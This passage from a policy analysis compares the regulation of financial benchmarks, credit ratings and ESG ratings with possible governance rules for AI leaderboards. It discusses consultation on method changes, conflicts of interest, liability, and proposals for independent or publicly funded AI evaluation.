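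The objection is that many benchmark makers are academics who never asked for official status. Researchers wrote BBQ to study social bias in question answering, and Prandi and colleagues later matched it to a category in the EU's code. If a regulator did the same and legal duties followed automatically, a group whose students had graduated would have to maintain a test it considered finished. Universities might respond by not releasing benchmarks, or by banning official use in the licence. The volunteers who look after Stanford's HELM leaderboards would have a good reason to take them down. Regulators would then depend more on companies such as Arena, whose conflicts of interest are greater.

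This objection is strong against duties that arise without the maker's consent, but much weaker if the maker applies for official status or sells its benchmark as evidence of compliance. Such a maker could reasonably be required to freeze the version in use, report serious faults within a fixed time, and disclose payments from the developers it tests. A university group could decline the status and remain liable only for deceit, as anyone is.

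If a benchmark's maker declines the duty to check it, that duty should fall on whoever decides to rely on it. A regulator could have outside experts check a random sample of questions before it writes an academic test into its rules. If three experts each spent half an hour on each of 100 questions, the audit would take 150 hours, a much smaller burden for the AI Office than for a doctoral student.

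## How are financial benchmarks and ratings regulated, and would such rules suit AI leaderboards?

Financial regulators have already dealt with private organisations whose published numbers affect other people's money. The costliest failure was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, panels of banks estimated their own borrowing costs. The banks' own trade association administered the rate, dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaging the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result, and the same banks traded many of them. On a panel of 16, eight estimates counted, so a small change in one of those eight could move the rate by an eighth as much. By raising its estimate by 0.01 percentage points, a bank could earn about $31,000 on a three-month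 position of $10 billion. No regulator policed the estimates. Between June 2012 and February 2013, US and UK authorities fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO).

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so developers do not submit numbers to it as banks did for LIBOR. LIBOR is closer to a leaderboard that copies scores from developers' announcements, or to Arena's practice of letting a developer choose which private variant's score to publish, because in each case an interested party selects the input.

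### The IOSCO principles

IOSCO's 19 principles for financial benchmarks are voluntary. Under them, administrators, the bodies that produce the benchmarks, should report every year how far they comply and explain any departure. An administrator may use its own method, but it should document the method, give its reasons, describe the benchmark's limits and say how it handles reports of errors.

IOSCO usually ranks expert judgement last among benchmark inputs, after completed transactions and firm bids and offers. With each figure it publishes, the administrator should also briefly explain how far it relied on judgement. An AI index can't follow this ranking when setting its weights, because no transaction shows how much coding should count. Its provider could still say which parts of a release it measured and which it chose.

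The principles also call for a committee or similar body to review the benchmark's design and challenge changes to it. If the administrator's owners or other businesses create a conflict of interest, that body should be independent and include a balanced range of users. Staff pay should not depend on the level of the benchmark. The administrator should publish a complaints policy, appoint an independent auditor, offer a channel for whistleblowers and keep records for five years. A small administrator that cannot separate certain duties may explain why instead, because IOSCO did not want the principles to keep newcomers out.

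An early IOSCO review, in 2014, found that the administrators of three interest-rate benchmarks had made good progress on governance but had more work to do on method and design, Mondo Visione reported. LIBOR's new administrator ran it under much stricter rules, but regulators still had it wound down because banks had largely stopped making the loans it was supposed to measure. An AI provider could likewise have an oversight committee, an auditor and a complaints policy, and still publish a test that is a poor guide to the work its readers need done.

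### The EU Benchmarks Regulation

The EU made similar rules binding in 2018. Article 13 of its Benchmarks Regulation, reproduced in *Article 13 Transparency* by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), requires an administrator to publish the key elements of its method and define what counts as a "material change". Before making such a change, the administrator must give notice with a clear time frame, let users comment, and then publish the comments and its responses. Detailed standards also require it to state its usual consultation period, the circumstances that justify a shorter one, and whether the benchmark would become less representative without the change. *Article 4 Material changes to the methodology* is the version in the handbook of the UK regulator, the FCA.

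These duties originally applied to almost every administrator, with some relief for small benchmarks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) acknowledged that they had put a "disproportionate regulatory burden" on smaller administrators. Since January 1, 2026, most of the rules have covered only critical and significant benchmarks, certain climate benchmarks and some commodity benchmarks. A benchmark normally becomes significant when the contracts and funds that use it in the EU reach €50 billion. A national authority can designate a smaller benchmark as significant in exceptional cases. Administrators of benchmarks below €50 billion can ask to opt in once use exceeds €20 billion, according to Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025). Clifford Chance's *EU cuts scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025) notes that many other jurisdictions never regulated benchmark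 administrators.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency gives an opinion on whether a borrower will repay, and the borrower usually pays for it. The EU has regulated these agencies since 2009 and tightened its rules in 2013. An agency may not advise the companies it rates or let its fees depend on the rating, and its analysts may not negotiate fees. An agency may not rate a company if someone who owns 10% or more of the agency also owns 10% or more of that company or sits on its board. It must disclose such links once the stakes reach 5%.

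Under the shareholder rule, Artificial Analysis would have to publish the stake of its investor who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board if that stake reached 5%, and might have to stop ranking OpenAI's models if it reached 10%. Arena would have to check how much Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed own of Arena, OpenAI and Anthropic. The ban on advice could be even harder for Arena to comply with, because it sells developers detailed feedback on models it also ranks.

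The agencies must also consult for a month on any material change to their methods, and then review every affected rating within six months. If an agency finds an error in its method, it must tell ESMA and the companies it rated, publish the error and correct it. No rule required anyone to take these steps when OpenAI found that at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty.

Article 35a of the regulation, added in 2013, lets investors and issuers claim damages from a rating agency that broke one of the regulation's listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected the rating. An investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably or with due care, and must give the court detailed evidence of the breach. National law defines terms such as "gross negligence". Investors suing under the article do not have to establish that an agency owes a duty to strangers,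 which was the central issue in the Australian councils' case against Standard & Poor's. But under a similar rule for leaderboards, the insurance broker who chose a model from a free leaderboard would still have to prove reasonable reliance and a loss that the error caused.

### Did the rating rules work?

ESMA has enforced the rules on conflicts of interest. In 2019 it fined Fitch about €5.1 million over ratings of companies whose boards included a large Fitch shareholder, and in 2021 it fined Moody's about €3.7 million, also over conflicts. These cases show that a regulator can detect and punish hidden ties, but they provide little evidence on whether ratings became more accurate. There appears to be no reported award of damages under Article 35a.

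The best evidence on accuracy comes from the United States, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made rating agencies easier to sue and gave regulators more power over them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found no sign that they became more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades, most likely because agencies protected themselves by being pessimistic. The study covers only corporate bonds. The rating failures of 2008 were mainly in mortgage securities, so the rules may have done more good there.

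A leaderboard provider facing the same liability couldn't protect itself by marking every model down, because the ranking would stay the same. It could instead replace scores with broad grades, declare more ties or refuse to rank models. Some of these changes would represent small differences between models more accurately than a one-point lead does, but buyers would get less information.

### ESG ratings

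ESG ratings grade companies and investments on environmental, social and governance matters. They resemble AI rankings more closely than credit ratings do, because they measure a contested quality and no later event shows which rater was right. A credit rating, by contrast, can be checked against whether the bond defaults. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. Differences in how raters measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which things they measured for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%. If AI indexes behave similarly, weights may be the smallest source of disagreement between them. But leading models often score so close together that a small difference in weights can still decide which ranks first.

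The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation has applied since July 2, 2026. Providers need authorisation from ESMA, which supervises them directly (ESMA, *ESG Rating Providers*). Established providers had until November 2 to apply for authorisation (Linklaters, *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*), so it is too early to judge the results. Providers must publish their methods and key assumptions and keep their rating work separate from their other business. Detailed standards on both requirements followed in July (summarised in A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities*, 2026). According to the trade site OneStop ESG, lawmakers borrowed much of this from the rules for credit rating agencies.

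The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) also has a process for "reasoned concerns" about a rating, a temporary regime for small providers, and an article that bars authorities from interfering with the content of ratings. Credit rating law has a similar ban. In both cases, lawmakers regulated how raters work but left the content of ratings to them, and any rule for AI leaderboards would need to do the same.

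| | IOSCO principles | EU financial benchmarks, since 2026 | EU credit ratings | EU ESG ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Benchmarks used in financial markets | Mainly critical and significant benchmarks | Agencies that issue ratings in the EU | Providers that offer ratings in the EU |
| Force | Voluntary, with yearly reports on compliance | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Supervisor | None of its own | National authorities or ESMA | ESMA | ESMA |
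| Change of method | Notice and consultation | Notice and consultation, period set by the administrator | One month's consultation, then review of affected ratings | Publication of methods and key assumptions |
| Conflicts | Disclose and manage them | Disclose and manage them | Ban on advice, limits on shareholders and fees | Separate rating from other business |
| Complaints and errors | Written complaints policy | Complaints procedure | Publish and correct errors in method | Reasoned concerns |
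| Special right to damages | None | None | Investors and issuers, under Article 35a | None |

### Artificial Analysis's updates under these rules

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis redesigned its index the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch and again within days. If the EU's rule on material changes had covered the index, the company would already have published a definition of "material". A sensible definition might be any change that moves a listed model's score by more than one point. Both redesigns would have met it, as would the August switch of LLM judges, which moved at least one model's score by more than a point.

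The company would then have published version 4.2 as a proposal, with a date and the affected elements. Anthropic could have objected that halving the weight of GDPval-AA hurt its model, a buyer could have asked for more weight on customer service, and the company would have had to answer in public. Its stated reason, that the index risked losing its usefulness, comes close to what the rule requires. Under IOSCO's principles, someone other than the designers would also have reviewed the weights, and the company would have kept records of rejected alternatives for at least five years. It could still have released the corrections in version 4.2 at once under its procedure for errors.

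The main drawback of consultation is delay. The EU rule sets no minimum period, but a month, as for credit ratings, would have kept the old index in place until early October. That index would have shown Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, an order that version 5 later reversed. If version 5 is the better guide, that lead would have misled buyers during September, although nobody has shown that version 5 predicts their needs better. The company published nine versions in eleven months, so consulting for a month on each, one after another, would have taken up nine of those months.

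The company could have avoided much of this delay by consulting in July, before Astra's scores existed, since it says it was already building version 5 then. It could have kept the tasks private and consulted only on the categories, weights and scoring rules. IOSCO also suggests running old and new benchmarks in parallel when an administrator replaces one. In a market that changes monthly, a week's notice and a month of publishing both versions' scores would probably serve readers better than a month's wait.

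### Do contracts settled on a leaderboard trigger the rules?

Under EU law, an index becomes a financial benchmark when it determines what a financial instrument pays. Kalshi and Polymarket settle contracts based on Arena's text leaderboard, so Arena could conceivably become a benchmark administrator without intending to. The contracts would first have to count as financial instruments, which is unclear because several European countries have treated these exchanges as unlicensed gambling.

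The question has no practical effect for now, because the exchanges' recorded trading on these contracts is less than 0.5% of the €50 billion threshold. A national authority could designate a smaller benchmark only if its unreliability would do comparable damage in that country, which is implausible for bets on chatbots. The rules in force until the end of 2025 were wider, and Arena would have faced a greater risk of regulation under them.

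Anti-manipulation law is more likely to apply, but to manipulators and exchanges rather than to the leaderboard's publisher. IOSCO recommends that countries make it an offence to manipulate a benchmark that a financial contract refers to, with no minimum size. Someone who planted votes on Arena to win a bet would be the target, much as the banks were. In the United States, exchanges overseen by the federal derivatives regulator must also avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. This puts the burden on Kalshi, which chose to use the ranking and earns money from the contracts. Arena never agreed to the contracts, and strangers should not be able to subject a publisher to licensing by betting on its numbers.

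### Proposals designed for AI

The simplest proposal is for leaderboards to adopt formal governance and conflict-of-interest policies. *Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* (2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, uses India as its case. India has 22 officially recognised languages and good tests for many of them, including MILU, but global leaderboards omit these tests and are not obliged to include them. The paper calls for regional leaderboards with independent governance from the start. Its consultation with 58 AI practitioners, a small group from one country, found a consistent preference for formal governance and for managing conflicts of interest through disclosure. However, disclosing a tie doesn't show how it affected the scores. Developers would also need a reason to care about a regional leaderboard's results.

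Public money is a more ambitious answer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models why private providers spend too little on keeping tests valid. A provider invests an amount I until its own marginal gain equals its marginal cost:

αV′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

B is the benchmark's validity, V its value to society, C the cost, and α the share of the value that the provider captures. Investment would be best for society if α were 1. If, for example, value rises with the logarithm of investment and cost with its square, a provider that captures a quarter of the value invests only half the ideal amount. The finding of underinvestment depends on assuming that α is below one, which is reasonable because readers benefit without paying. The model does not show that a government would spend the money better. The paper also uses data from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in expert labour, to argue that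 hard questions need scarce experts.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, ask who could run public tests of AI for lawyers. Such tests are needed. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool invented material in 33% of the study's test queries, while the company reported an error rate of 10%. Outsiders could not compare the two figures because they did not know the company's questions. Guha and colleagues conclude that nobody in the market combines the money, the expertise and the right incentives. Vendors can bias the tests, law firms want to keep results from rivals, academics lack access to the products, and public bodies lack technical staff.

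They therefore match the institution to the budget. With a large budget, a public agency or foundation would do all the work itself, as NIST has done for face recognition since 1994, using private images so that vendors cannot train on them. With a medium budget, a consortium would divide the work: public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, and law firms would supply money and experts. With a small budget, grants would pay for tests of tools used by people without lawyers. The consortium is the most exposed to capture, because firms will join only if the tasks suit them and may demand that results stay private for a time. NIST's face tests are a strong precedent, and the FTC's case against IntelliVision shows that an authority can use such results. But face recognition can be scored against correct answers, which often don't exist for legal tasks such as writing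 a persuasive brief.

Developers' money could also reach evaluators indirectly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns, and assessors would rotate between companies. As a warning, they cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it.

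Pooling removes the incentive to please a single customer but not the incentive to please customers as a group, since they might not contribute again if they all disliked the tests the fund paid for. Rotation also requires enough qualified assessors. In 2010 the US Senate backed a similar idea for credit ratings, in which a public board would have assigned rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress reduced it to a study and regulators never adopted it.

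*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests somewhat like supervised school examinations. Questions would stay secret until the test begins, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and the system would sign its logs so that nobody could alter them. Before each round, a network of validators would publish digital fingerprints of the questions and answers, then reveal a random sample for checking. This would catch a provider that quietly changed an answer key. But developers usually run their strongest models on their own computers, so they would see the questions once the test started, and the questions would be secret only for their first use. The proposal also does little about how scores are weighted or whether the questions matter to buyers. The paper compares the oversight AI needs to that provided by agencies such as Moody's,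 but these are a poor model because they overrated many mortgage securities before 2008.

*The Benchmark Trap* goes furthest, arguing that regulators should provide places where diverse groups can deliberate on evaluations and contest decisions, with tests that are local, specific to a use and repeated over time. It also draws on criticism that users of open voting platforms such as Chatbot Arena supply free labour without any chance to discuss or dissent. This criticism is fair, since voters only choose the better of two answers and have no say over how votes become a ranking. But the paper does not say who would take part, who would decide when they disagree, or what it would cost. Amsterdam's consultation is a modest working version, in which the city's experts and the chatbot's users wanted different things. A deliberative body would have to accommodate such disagreement, perhaps by publishing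 two rankings.

### The case against regulation

Regulation can give more influence to the companies it is meant to restrain. If Artificial Analysis had to consult on every redesign, the most detailed comments would come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have sales at stake and staff to write them. A hospital that wanted more weight on medical accuracy would probably not hear about the consultation. IOSCO's remedy is an oversight body with balanced membership, but someone has to recruit and pay the members who represent buyers.

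The best-documented objection to such rules is that they raise the cost of entering the market. The EU cut back its benchmark rules on these grounds after about eight years, and the European Commission, in proposing the change, questioned whether the requirements were proportionate. The three largest rating agencies still hold more than 90% of the EU market, although lawmakers tried to encourage smaller ones. Arena could afford a compliance department, but the volunteers who maintain Stanford's HELM leaderboards could not. In the United States, a rule prescribing how publishers revise their rankings would also face a First Amendment challenge.

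These objections are strongest against licensing and much weaker against a duty to publish a method, define a material change, disclose payments and large shareholders, and correct known errors, because a provider can do most of that on a web page. Lawmakers could also exempt small and unpaid providers. Revenue from ranked developers would be a better threshold than the EU's €50 billion, because it measures the conflict of interest directly and the provider already has the figure. The EU's threshold would not work because payments are rarely tied to AI rankings.

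Competition, the usual alternative to regulation, has sometimes done harm in the ratings market. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to the two largest agencies, the incumbents' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Borrowers choose and pay their agencies, so a strict agency can lose business to a more lenient one.

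AI developers have less power than borrowers, since they cannot normally stop a provider from ranking a public model. But they choose which ranking to advertise and where to buy evaluations, so ten competing leaderboards give ten developers a chance to be first somewhere. Competition for readers can instead reward providers for pointing out flaws. Epoch AI gains credibility by marking SWE-bench Verified as flawed while the official page does not mention the flaws. The ICML paper finds that this pressure is limited, because providers fix failures when paying customers notice them. A ranking can keep misjudging models in Hindi or Swahili because the people it misleads do not pay the provider and have no other ranking to use.
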